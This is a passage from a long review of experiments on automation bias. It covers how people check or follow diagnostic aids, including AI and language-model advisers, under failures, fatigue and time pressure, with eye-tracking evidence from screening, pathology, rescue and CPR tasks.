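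Poor memory in general doesn't explain this, because all but four of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis could recall every necessary reading they had checked.

The students who wrongly reported a normal nitrogen flow gave the reading they would have seen if the aid had been right. They may never have registered the real number, or they may have registered it vaguely and, when asked, filled the gap with the value the diagnosis implied. The questions came too soon for much ordinary forgetting, but the answers don't show which of these happened. Either way, the students didn't use the reading as evidence against the diagnosis.

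It is uncertain how common this failure is. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. In the second, 5 of 11 had, and in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, only about a fifth had. In that last experiment, thorough checking was also clearly linked to catching the error. Over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who later followed it.

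These results conflict less than they appear to. When many students skip half the readings, skipping causes most of their errors, and the number of clicks predicts fairly well who will make them. Click counts explain little when nearly everyone opens nearly every reading, and inattention then accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors. A supervisor who checks only whether the operator opened the right pages or ticked the right boxes would miss the errors caused by inattention.

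### What a single failure changes

Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Under 5 percent of them followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with about 20 percent of the other students.

In the groups that worked for two hours, students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale at intervals. Trust fell sharply after the early failure, was still low after the aid had given five correct diagnoses, and then rose slowly. According to Manzey and colleagues, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure, and even then trust did not reach the level of students whose aid had always been right. The students' checking did not follow this pattern and stayed at about 97 percent of the necessary readings while their trust recovered.

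Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects how much trust they report. They did not test why, but the rule for a single check suggests one possible reason. After one wrong diagnosis and five correct ones, the aid has been wrong one time in six. After 20 correct ones, it has been wrong one time in 21, or about 5 percent, so the student is right to trust it more. But 5 percent is well above the 1.4 percent at which a five-second check was no longer worth making in the control-room example, so the student still has good reason to check every diagnosis.

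Habit may also have contributed, since a student who starts the day by checking everything soon gets quick at it. The scores also had little room to rise. Even students who had encountered no failure opened 92 percent of the necessary readings, so the two groups differed by about one reading in twenty.

The groups are too small to show how long the protection lasts. Among students with an early failure, none of the 22 who then saw five correct diagnoses followed the wrong one at the end, while 2 of the 22 who saw twenty did. The protection might have begun to decline, or those two students might have been inattentive.

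### Which failures to show in training

If one failure makes operators more careful, trainers could stage one deliberately. The Berlin experiments support this, provided the failure matches the behavior trainers want to improve. Students who had trained with missed faults scanned more but did not check diagnoses better, while those who had trained with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses better but did not scan more.

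The order of events in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues makes the separation more striking. The aid gave its wrong diagnosis on the fourteenth and last fault. It had already failed to report two faults during the test itself, the second immediately before the wrong diagnosis. Anyone who thought of the aid as a single adviser therefore had a strong and recent reason to doubt it, yet about three-quarters of the students followed the diagnosis.

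Bahner and colleagues see some of this as good, because an operator who can tell which part of a device is unreliable needn't distrust the rest. They also point out that in a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, distrust of one function spread to others, so whether operators limit their distrust to the unreliable part may depend on the system or on how people learn to use it.

Another group of researchers later trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task and tested them after a week. During training, the automation worked perfectly for some people, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for others, and sometimes missed faults for the rest. In the test, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, which agrees with the Berlin result. The training had led to differences in trust between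 the groups, but these disappeared during the test.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include a failure of every function the operator will rely on. For an aid with one alarm and one diagnosis, that means two kinds of exercise. A language model that advises on the diagnosis, the dose and the order of steps can go wrong in many more ways, and the experiments don't show whether practice with some of its errors would protect against the others.

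Staged failures also reduce the problem without removing it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 2 of the 44 students who had met an early failure still followed the aid when it failed a second time. But a fall from 20 percent to under 5 percent would be worth having in most control rooms. The evidence against relying on instructions alone is stronger, because every student in these experiments had been warned that the aid could be wrong, and some still followed it when it was.

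### Checking after a night without sleep

Earlier work with the cabin task, without a diagnostic aid, had found that people short of sleep looked up less information, so tired operators might also rely more heavily on an aid. The Berlin researchers tested this with 32 students, who each worked two sessions, one week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., after the student had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half the students had the aid that gave only a diagnosis, and half had the one that did the whole repair.

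The students checked more when they were tired. At night they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings and spent about 23 seconds on a check, compared with 92 percent and about 20 seconds by day. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which half of the students did by day and the other half at night. Seven of the 16 students in the daytime group followed it, as did one of the 16 in the night group.

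This experiment also closely linked the students' errors to incomplete checks. The seven who missed the error during the day had opened fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on, and they opened about 62 percent of them when the diagnosis was wrong. The nine who caught the error opened all of them.

The researchers think that the students knew they were tired and took extra care to make up for it. Checking may also have helped them stay awake. Either way, it had drawbacks, as the students rated the work as more effortful at night and responded more slowly to the connection symbol. When the aid stopped working in the last block, students who had relied on it for the whole repair took considerably longer to find faults at night than by day.

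The experiment doesn't establish that tired staff are safer with an aid, because the participants were healthy students after one sleepless night and the task left them some spare capacity. The researchers suggest that the extra care may appear only when the workload is fairly low. A nurse with six patients at the end of a fourth night shift may have no effort to spare for checking. Still, the result is evidence against the view that operators always check less when they are in worse condition.

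### How far the figures carry

These experiments all used versions of the same simulation, but the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from under 5 percent to about 75 percent.

| Experiment and group | Correct diagnoses beforehand | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, all students | 11 | 17 of 23 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment, aided groups | 18 | 18 of 42 |
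| Second experiment, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 5 or 20 | 9 of 44 |
| Second experiment, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 5 or 20 | 2 of 44 |
| Sleep-loss experiment, by day | 36 over two sessions | 7 of 16 |
| Sleep-loss experiment, at night | 36 over two sessions | 1 of 16 |

Neither the number of correct diagnoses beforehand nor, in any obvious way, the thoroughness of the training explains the range. Students in both the second experiment and the sleep-loss experiment had to pass a practical test first, yet the first wrong diagnosis misled 20 percent of those who met it at the end of the session in the second experiment and 44 percent of those who met it by day in the sleep-loss experiment. The difference may be due to the particular fault or the particular students. Each person met the decisive wrong diagnosis only once, so in a group of 16, two people more or less change the result by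 12.5 percentage points. None of these percentages alone is a reliable estimate of how often operators follow wrong advice. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between aided and manual work or between people who were forewarned and people who were not, are much more reliable.

Manzey and colleagues are most concerned that the experiments were short. The steady 93.5 percent is weak evidence about an operator in the third year with the same system.

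Other features of the simulation could make errors rarer or more common than in real work. Errors should be rarer because the simulated readings contradicted the wrong diagnosis beyond doubt, whereas a real instrument panel is often ambiguous. But nobody could be hurt, and engineering students may take less care with an imaginary cabin than operators would with a real one. AutoCAMS also hides readings until a student chooses to look at them, so students can't notice a strange value in passing, as operators can at an ordinary panel.

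The students could also decide how long to check. The clock on the screen counted up from the start of the fault rather than down to a deadline. A student who spent 40 seconds on a check instead of 20 had more trouble holding the oxygen level and fell behind with the carbon dioxide entries, but could still finish checking before ordering the repair.

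## Experiments on time pressure

Students in the simulated cabin had no deadline for a check, but operators in an emergency often have one. Several research groups have therefore given people the same task with a long and a short deadline. Rushed participants followed the aid more in some experiments but not in others, and following it more sometimes improved their decisions.

### Screening bags in half the time

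Airport security staff search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, sometimes with software that flags suspicious bags. In *The impact of time pressure* (2020), Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey used a laboratory version of this job to study deadlines. Participants worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. They had 9 seconds to inspect some images and 4.5 seconds for others. In the first experiment, the aid's advice appeared before the participant inspected the image. In the second, it appeared after the inspection but before the final decision.

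When the advice came first, the short deadline made decisions worse, with or without an aid. When the advice came second, the short deadline still worsened the decisions of people who worked alone, but not of those who had either aid. Neither experiment showed an overall benefit from rushing. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have. In a yes-or-no task, this generally means they overruled the aid more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

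The order may have mattered because advice that arrives after the inspection can't influence it, so even a hurried look gives the person an independent view to compare with the aid's. But late advice also can't shorten the inspection or direct it to the right place. An emergency team that always formed its own view first would lose much of the speed it bought the aid for.

Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid reduces the harm from time pressure only if its advice comes second, but their later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, casts some doubt on the "only". In that study, people looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made them worse at telling images with a target from images without one when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They also searched less with the aid, so they presumably knew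 its advice while searching. If so, a good enough aid can make up for a rushed search even when its advice comes early. But people with the aid still did worse than the aid alone at both levels of time pressure.

### What people leave out when they hurry

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) hid most of each image to measure how much of it participants inspected, since their decisions alone wouldn't show this. Participants saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second before grey covered it. They then used the mouse to move a window that revealed about 6 percent of the image at a time. The 45 participants, all novices, had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, they had an aid that was right 85 percent of the time and gave its advice before the image appeared.

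Participants with 10 seconds answered correctly about 90 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent of the time for those with 5 seconds. The additional errors were more often missed weapons than false alarms. This may be partly because the experimenters counted a late answer as a decision that the bag was safe.

Participants with less time moved the window faster, uncovering about 15 percent of the picture per second instead of 11 percent. They also gave up sooner on bags that contained no weapon, so they declared these bags safe on less evidence. When a bag did contain a weapon, they uncovered about as much of the picture as participants with more time, but they did so faster and missed more weapons.

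Which weapons participants missed depended partly on where they expected to find them. Within each half of the experiment, 70 percent of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the picture. Participants with 10 seconds found weapons equally well everywhere, but those with 5 seconds were about 5 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter. An operator who has learned where faults usually appear may similarly cut a check short and skip the reading that would have revealed an unusual one.

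Shorter deadlines made people inspect less, at least when there was nothing to find, but did not make them depend more on the aid. Participants stopped searching safe bags earlier with the aid than without it, by a similar amount at both deadlines. With only 45 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the deadlines.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to rely on this aid. Participants were right 88 percent of the time without it, slightly more often than the aid was, and 86 percent of the time with it. This argument is sound if a missed weapon and a false alarm are equally bad, but the aid missed only 1 weapon in 30, while rushed participants missed four or five. If they had obeyed the aid, they would have caught more weapons and stopped about three more of every 30 harmless bags. That might be worthwhile in an experiment where half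 the bags contain a weapon. At a real airport hardly any do, so obeying the aid would mostly mean searching more harmless bags.

### When rushing improves the result

Earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and his colleagues had found that rushed people follow an aid more, and sometimes benefit. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarise the best-known result, from Rice and Keller (2009). People with a highly reliable aid and plenty of time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. When they had to hurry, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

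In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated task with an uncrewed aircraft, and varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. Rushed participants depended more on the aid. Their results improved when the aid was highly reliable and got worse when it wasn't.

A made-up example shows how the same change in behaviour can have opposite effects. Suppose an operator with plenty of time rejects 10 percent of an aid's correct advice and catches 60 percent of its errors. When rushed, the operator rejects only 2 percent of the correct advice but catches only 20 percent of the errors. If the task has two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one.

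| Aid is right | Operator is right, with plenty of time | Operator is right, when rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 88.5% | 94.1% |
| 70% of the time | 81.0% | 74.6% |

With these figures, hurrying leads to more correct decisions if the aid is right more than about five times in six. But the rushed operator follows 80 percent of the wrong advice with either aid, compared with 40 percent when there is plenty of time. Time pressure with the better aid therefore leads to more correct decisions overall but makes the operator much worse at catching a rare and disastrous error. Both measures are valid, and much of the dispute about time pressure comes from researchers choosing one or the other.

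Tunstall and Rice also varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less with easy targets than with difficult ones. This makes sense if pressure helps by stopping people from overruling good advice, because people who can see the target clearly have less reason to overrule the advice.

Operators who get used to complying with an aid under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure eases. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Those who had been rushed in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had more time to overrule the aid, and they performed just as well. The habit was useful with this aid, but with a less accurate one, operators might keep accepting errors even when they were no longer rushed.

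Differences in the aids and tasks explain part of the conflict with the luggage experiments. According to Rieger and colleagues, the earlier studies also used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid. Five seconds was enough to search part of a bag and form an opinion, but someone who only has time to glance at the picture may have little to go on except the aid's advice. People might therefore shorten their checks as soon as the deadline tightens, but start deferring to the aid only when the deadline is extremely short. An experiment with a range of deadlines could test this.

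### Seeing the aid's reasoning

An aid that displays how it reached its answer might help operators who have too little time to work out whether its advice is right. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a task in which participants assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. An aid recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts or rejects the recommendation after either 25 or 12 seconds.

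*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the task in which a map shows how long each of two vehicles would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it. The map also marks conditions that change these values, such as rain, and a table gives the importance of each value for the mission. The fuller display adds a chart of the scores the aid calculated and the conditions included in the calculation. If the calculation omits rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the chart. The chart makes the error easier to find, but only for someone who compares it with the map.

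In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, participants with 12 seconds used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload than those with 25. With the fuller display, participants were more accurate, trusted the aid more and found it more usable. However, the display did not reduce the harm the short deadline did to accuracy and workload. It is still worth keeping because it helped overall, but designers can't count on an explanation to make up for a shorter deadline.

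Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, report that in the time-pressure experiment the fuller display helped participants accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice, and made them more inclined to agree overall. Similarly, across the six experiments with this kind of task pooled in the 2025 paper, the fuller display on average increased acceptance of correct advice but did not reliably increase rejection of wrong advice. A clear explanation may reassure people without leading them to look at the map.

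People also don't always want the explanation. When participants in the 2025 experiments could choose between the two displays, they chose the fuller one for only 41 percent of missions. They chose it more often for missions they found difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Under the rule for a single check, higher stakes should justify looking more, but the last result suggests that people may not make this adjustment by themselves.

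### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most participants in these experiments were students or other novices, and many of the aids were simulations with planned errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with specialists and a working AI system, the one in which 28 pathology experts abandoned 38 correct evaluations of tissue images after seeing wrong AI estimates. The experts had given their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. An evaluation counted as correct if the expert placed the share of tumour cells on the right side of 25 percent, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing.

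The AI misled the experts into abandoning a correct evaluation in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their final estimates were on average 28 percentage points from the true value with the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition, so the difference of about 8 points has a standard error of roughly 6 and could easily be due to chance.

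There is better evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight when they had to hurry. If *I* is an expert's own estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the expert's final answer, Rosbach and colleagues calculate the weight as

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

An expert who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and then answers 30 percent gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the expert keeps the original estimate and 1 if the expert adopts the AI's. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference.

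The two-week gap makes these weights hard to interpret. Experts don't always give the same estimate twice, so an expert who ignored the AI would still score above zero if their second estimate differed from the first. For the same reason, experts may have abandoned some of the 38 evaluations through ordinary inconsistency, especially for images close to the 25 percent threshold. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many evaluations experts abandon for this reason.

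Giving the AI more weight may also have been sensible. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The experiment was too small to establish that the AI reduced the harm from hurrying, but rushed experts with the AI were on average closer to the truth than unhurried experts without it. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, which protects them from its errors but also limits what they gain from its good advice.

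Other measures are even weaker evidence of checking. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds per decision. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time. Salatino and colleagues link this to excessive reliance on the AI, but they analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they followed the AI's advice. People may also feel less responsible because someone else set the deadline.

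### Still images and changing situations

An X-ray image stays the same while someone inspects it, but an emergency can change during the check. The first reading may be out of date by the time the operator takes the last one, and advice that was right when it appeared may be wrong by the time the check ends. An operator who waits can also learn things that a still image can't show, such as whether the patient is getting worse.

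Taking time to look also has different consequences in the luggage task and in a real emergency. Participants in the task lost nothing by using all their time, but they could not look after the deadline. In a real emergency, each second of delay usually does more harm, and there is no countdown, so the operator has to estimate how much time is left as well as decide how to use it. Rosbach and colleagues make a related point about pathology, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting rather than a limit on each one.

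Emergency staff can also act and check at the same time. A control-room operator might start a step that is easy to reverse while a colleague reads the gauge, then stop if the reading contradicts the aid. The experiments with images recorded one final answer per case, so they can't show whether people under pressure would check this way.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied something closer to a changing situation in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*. Participants matched missiles to missions, and the timing requirements changed towards the end of the task. Participants then used the automation significantly more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem. People who ask an aid for help more often may still compare its answers with the situation, so the number of requests doesn't show whether they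 checked less.

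## Eye-tracking studies of how people scan while an aid advises them

Operators at an ordinary instrument panel can see a reading without requesting it, so researchers have no requests to count but can record eye movements. An eye tracker uses cameras, mounted under a screen or built into glasses or a headset, to estimate many times a second where a person is looking. It can show whether someone who receives advice also looks at the evidence, and how much they scan the rest of the scene.

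### What an eye tracker measures

The eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to the next (a saccade). People take in fine detail during fixations. Researchers divide the display into regions, such as the aid's messages and the main instruments, and measure how long a person looks at each region and how often their gaze shifts between regions.

The right eye-tracking measure depends on the kind of error. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe several that aviation researchers use, including the share of time spent looking at each region. A pilot who spends 30 percent of a flight looking at the main display may still have looked away during the ten seconds that mattered. For omission errors, the time between two looks at the same instrument is more useful, because a problem can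 develop unseen in that gap. To study how people check advice, researchers need to know what they looked at between receiving the advice and acting on it.

Many of these measures are hard to interpret alone. Short fixations may mean that an expert reads an instrument quickly or that a tired operator barely looks at it. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, so a bright text window can shrink them even if effort stays the same.

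### Looking is not the same as noticing

Pilots can look at a label that is always in view without taking it in, much as some students in the cabin simulation did with readings they opened. Mumaw and Billman summarise a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400. During cruise, the researchers put the automation into a mode that would not begin the descent at the planned point, and a label on the display named that mode. Only four pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label and did nothing.

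The four who acted had presumably looked at the label too, in which case 9 of the 13 pilots who looked at it left the wrong mode in place. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. Some may not have registered which mode the label showed, while others may have read it correctly without knowing what that mode does. The eye tracker records the same fixation in both cases, but a clearer display might help the first group, while training might help the second. Sarter and colleagues therefore also asked the pilots how each mode worked.

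*Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025), a study of air traffic warnings, gives an idea of how common this is. In the study, 26 postgraduate students watched a 50-minute recording of an air traffic display and counted the aircraft that entered, landed and took off. Meanwhile, 189 warnings appeared one at a time, for ten seconds each, and the students had to record each one's type. None was a working controller, but all had passed a test on the warning types.

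The students handled about 89 percent of the warnings correctly. Of the rest, they never looked at 328, looked at 109 without recording them, and recorded 95 as the wrong type. The eye tracker showed that they had looked at the warning in 38 percent of these failures.

The students looked at the warnings they failed to record about as often, and for about as long, as at those they recorded correctly, but they tended to look at them later, when less of the ten seconds remained. Some students may therefore have noticed a warning but run out of time or forgotten to record it, so some of the 109 cases may not be examples of looking without seeing. These cases were more common when one warning immediately followed another, which could be a problem with any aid that sends many messages.

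Gaze data can also make people seem less aware than they are. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots can notice a fast-changing altitude, or a large movement by the other pilot, with their peripheral vision. They recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots say aloud, whether they can report a value after the display goes blank, and above all whether they take the right action.

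Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026), in *HRI-SA*, tested how well eye movements reveal a lapse while it is happening. Thirty people supervised robots exploring simulated disaster sites and had to notice when a robot got stuck, took a wrong turn or sent pictures of a possible casualty. Every five seconds, a computer model estimated from the supervisor's eye movements whether the supervisor was being slow to notice that a robot needed help. It detected 89 percent of these delays, but its combined score for catching delays and avoiding false alarms implies that roughly 45 percent of its alarms were false. Adding some basic information about the task reduced that share to roughly 28 percent. Gaze is therefore useful evidence of a lapse, but a researcher who relied on it alone would often be wrong.

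### A search-and-rescue game with a language model

In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked people's eyes while a language model advised them on a task with a time limit. They conclude that the success of such teamwork depends on whether the operator can compare the model's guidance with ground truth.

Thirteen people from Oklahoma State University played a computer game in which they searched a building for victims. They could see only nearby squares. They had to avoid fire and find keys of the matching colour to open locked doors. Each victim looked like a symmetrical letter T, while decoys were slightly lopsided. Players rescued a victim by moving next to it and picking it up.

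The victims lost health with each step and could die before the player arrived. They lost health faster near fire, especially if they faced it, and were least likely to die near a door. Players could not see anyone's health and had to work out these rules for themselves. They gained 10 points for rescuing a living victim and lost 10 for picking up a decoy or 20 for picking up a dead victim.

Each person played three trials in random order, each ending after 15 minutes or 1,000 moves. One trial had no aid. In the other two, players could press a key to see the victims' health for five seconds and receive written directions from the language model. These were either a single sentence or a briefing of three or four sentences, in the style of a coordinator speaking over the radio. The model worked from a table that listed each object, its distance, whether the player could reach it, and whether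 each victim was likely to survive until the player arrived.

With the model, players rescued about two more victims per 100 steps and scored about 267 more points, but they did not save significantly more victims in total. Under the scoring rules, a gain of 267 points would normally take about 27 extra rescues, but players could also gain that much by leaving alone 13 dead victims they would otherwise have picked up. The aid showed them which victims were dead, so it probably helped largely by giving them information they lacked.

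The result for victims saved is also very uncertain. Oveisi and Manjunatha analysed counts on a logarithmic scale and estimated a gain of 0.035 with a standard error of 0.206, which is compatible with anything from about 30 percent fewer victims saved to about 55 percent more. The experiment was too small to show that the model made no difference to the number saved.

### What players looked at

The players looked at the scene less when they had the language model. Oveisi and Manjunatha had divided them into "experts" and "novices", and the decrease was larger for the novices. The table shows the estimated changes for each group. Each figure for experts is the estimate for novices plus the estimated difference between the groups, assuming the statistical model was coded in the usual way.

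| Change with the language model | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the scene | −0.184 | −0.070 |
| Time looking at the chat window | +0.092 | +0.047 |
| Average length of a fixation | −19 milliseconds | −2 milliseconds |

The first two rows are probably shares of looking time. If so, novices spent about 18 percentage points less of their time looking at the scene, and experts about 7 points less. Only the difference in time on the scene was statistically significant. The novices' time in the chat window rose by about half as much as their time on the scene fell, so reading the messages doesn't account for the whole change. They may also have looked at the keyboard or other parts of the screen.

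Oveisi and Manjunatha suggest that the experts kept up a "verification loop", continuing to watch the environment and comparing the model's guidance with what they saw. As further evidence, they note that the experts' numbers of fixations and saccades rose more with the model than the novices' did.

But these counts are hard to interpret. On the logarithmic scale, they imply that experts made almost three times as many fixations with the model as without it, while the average fixation was hardly any shorter, so the total time they spent fixating would have almost tripled too. More active scanning alone is unlikely to explain this. The trials with the model may have lasted longer, since a player who never stopped to read could reach 1,000 moves well before the 15 minutes were up. The eye tracker may also have lost more data in the trials without the model.

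Players also had to look at the scene to follow the advice. Someone told to go north through the red door has to find the door, even if they trust the advice. The total time players spent looking at the scene therefore doesn't show whether they were checking the advice or just navigating. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether players looked at the evidence relevant to the advice before they moved.

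### Did checking make the players safer?

The experiment could not test whether checking protected players from mistakes, because Oveisi and Manjunatha did not deliberately include wrong advice. They leave incorrect and conflicting guidance to future work. Without a known error to catch, a player who checks every instruction has little advantage over one who follows it without checking. Researchers can test whether checking helps by giving wrong advice on purpose, as one group did while tracking the eyes of intensive-care doctors.

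Oveisi and Manjunatha also did not measure situation awareness directly, which they could have done by stopping the game and asking players where the nearest fire was or which doors they had passed. Without such questions, the idea that novices lost awareness because they looked at the scene less is a guess. Some novices may have needed to look at the scene less because they already had directions from the model.

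Even a careful player could not check the most important part of the guidance, because the model had access to each victim's health and players could see it only by asking the aid. A player could check that a door was locked or that a victim was not a decoy, but could only infer from the surroundings whether a distant victim was still alive. In real rescue work, a coordinator with data from a drone or a medical sensor may have a similar advantage over a person on the ground. That person could then catch errors about the route by comparing the advice with the visible scene, but not errors about whom to rescue first.

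The "experts" were players who did better on two attention tests, rather than experienced rescuers. Before the game, all 13 players tracked moving objects in one test and looked for a T among slightly asymmetrical shapes in the other. An algorithm then divided them into two groups by accuracy and speed. The second test closely resembled finding victims in the game, so the better group may simply have needed less effort to recognise a victim, which would have left them more time to look around. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether years of rescue work teach people to check an aid.

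The experts did not perform significantly better than the novices or gain significantly more from the model. Their estimated gains in points and victims saved were larger, but with 13 players in total, chance could easily explain the difference. The results therefore don't show whether checking helped.

Each person also played alone, so the same person had to read the messages, check them and steer. In a team, one member could read the guidance while another watched the scene. The format of the guidance may matter too, because the model wrote as if speaking over a radio but players had to read its words. Spoken advice would have let them keep their eyes on the scene, though Mumaw and Billman warn that a pilot listening to a complicated radio message may look at a display without attending to it.

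Although the experiment was small, it provides fairly good evidence that written guidance draws people's eyes away from the scene, because the change in gaze was large compared with its uncertainty. It provides much weaker evidence that the experts checked the guidance, and none that a check prevented an error.

### A resuscitation display that competes with the patient

Augmented-reality headsets project graphics onto the wearer's view of the real world, so a responder can see guidance near the patient without turning to a separate screen. *Will You Be Aware* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied one that guides people through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). A coloured circle above the responder's wrist showed how deeply they were pressing on the chest. A gauge and short messages such as "Speed up!" showed whether the pace was right, and a timer ran in the upper left.

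The aid could help with compressions but had no information about what else was happening to the patient. Responders had to notice that for themselves, so the experiment mainly tested scanning. Qu and colleagues recruited 36 people and analysed data from 30, after technical problems with the other six. The 30 ranged from complete beginners to two certified CPR instructors. All read instructions to watch the patient and the surroundings and to respond to anything unusual.

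In each of three trials, participants pressed on a mannequin's chest for up to a minute. After 30 to 40 seconds, red liquid soaked through the mannequin's shirt in one trial, and foam came out of its mouth in another. Both appeared 21 centimetres from where the participant was pressing. If the participant did not react within five seconds, the headset went dark and the researchers asked what they had noticed, what it meant and what they planned to do.

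Participants showed poor awareness in 24 of these 60 trials (9 of the 30 with bleeding and 15 of the 30 with vomiting). In 19 of the 24, they had not correctly perceived the event. In the other five, they had seen it but misunderstood it or responded in a way that made no sense. One participant saw blood, didn't know what had happened and carried on.

In the third trial, a virtual ambulance approached with its siren on. Only 1 of the 36 people tried to find it, and most thought the siren meant the trial was over. Qu and colleagues left this trial out of the analysis.

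In the 7 to 21 seconds before the bleeding or vomiting began, participants who went on to show good awareness spent about 18 to 24 percentage points less of their fixation time on the virtual graphics than the others did, and they made larger eye movements. These differences can't be a reaction to the event because they came before it. In the cabin simulation, by contrast, students may have read more slowly because they had already noticed something odd.

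The participants with good awareness looked at the display less often, but each look was longer than their other fixations. They may have read the guidance properly and then turned back to the patient.

It is less clear that the display caused the others to miss events, because nobody performed CPR without it. Chest compressions are tiring, and people may stare at their hands even without a graphic above them. Participants who were confident in their compressions may also have needed the display less and been freer to look around. Under the five-second limit, a person who would have noticed the blood after six seconds counted as unaware.

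Practice with unexpected events seemed to help. Good awareness was about 31 percentage points more common in the second of the two analysed trials than in the first. After one unexpected event with the mannequin, a participant has good reason to expect another. A real responder who has never seen a patient vomit during CPR is more like a participant in the first trial, so the overall figures may understate how often people would miss such an event.

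In the vomiting trials, people who rated themselves as better at shifting attention tended to have worse awareness. Qu and colleagues link this to research in which people overestimate their ability to multitask. However, they found no such relation when they combined the two kinds of trial, so it may be a chance result.

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) compared an augmented-reality display with a phone for working with robots. With augmented reality, participants looked at the map less, but they shifted that attention to other virtual graphics, not to their physical surroundings. They initially noticed more about the robot, but their awareness of their surroundings was about as low as with the phone. Overlaying graphics on the real world therefore does not ensure that people look at what is behind the graphics.

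As a possible remedy, Qu and colleagues trained a computer model to recognise the eye movements that come before poor awareness. From seven seconds of gaze, it correctly predicted good or poor awareness 83 percent of the time in people who were not in its training data. Always predicting good awareness would have been right 58 percent of the time. The model's predictions of poor awareness were right about 79 percent of the time.

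A headset could use such predictions to simplify its display or warn the wearer, but Qu and colleagues did not test whether this would help anyone notice the bleeding sooner. A command-centre simulation in *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tried cues triggered by gaze, with some success. For CPR, showing less information might be a simpler remedy, since Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the timer and written statistics may have overloaded some participants.

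### Scanning for polyps while software marks them

Colonoscopy is rarely an emergency, but as in an emergency, the scene keeps moving while an aid gives advice. A doctor passes a camera into the large intestine, then slowly withdraws it while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor checks a box by examining the tissue inside it, and also has to scan the rest of the image for polyps the software missed.

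Where doctors look during an endoscopy affects what they find. Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, reviewed 19 papers, some of which linked particular viewing patterns with finding more polyps. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a summary from the American Gastroenterological Association, gives stronger evidence from a randomised trial, in which doctors found adenomas in 53 percent of patients when a system guided their gaze towards the edges of the screen, compared with 39 percent without it. If detection software makes doctors scan less widely, it could therefore lead them to miss polyps that it doesn't mark.

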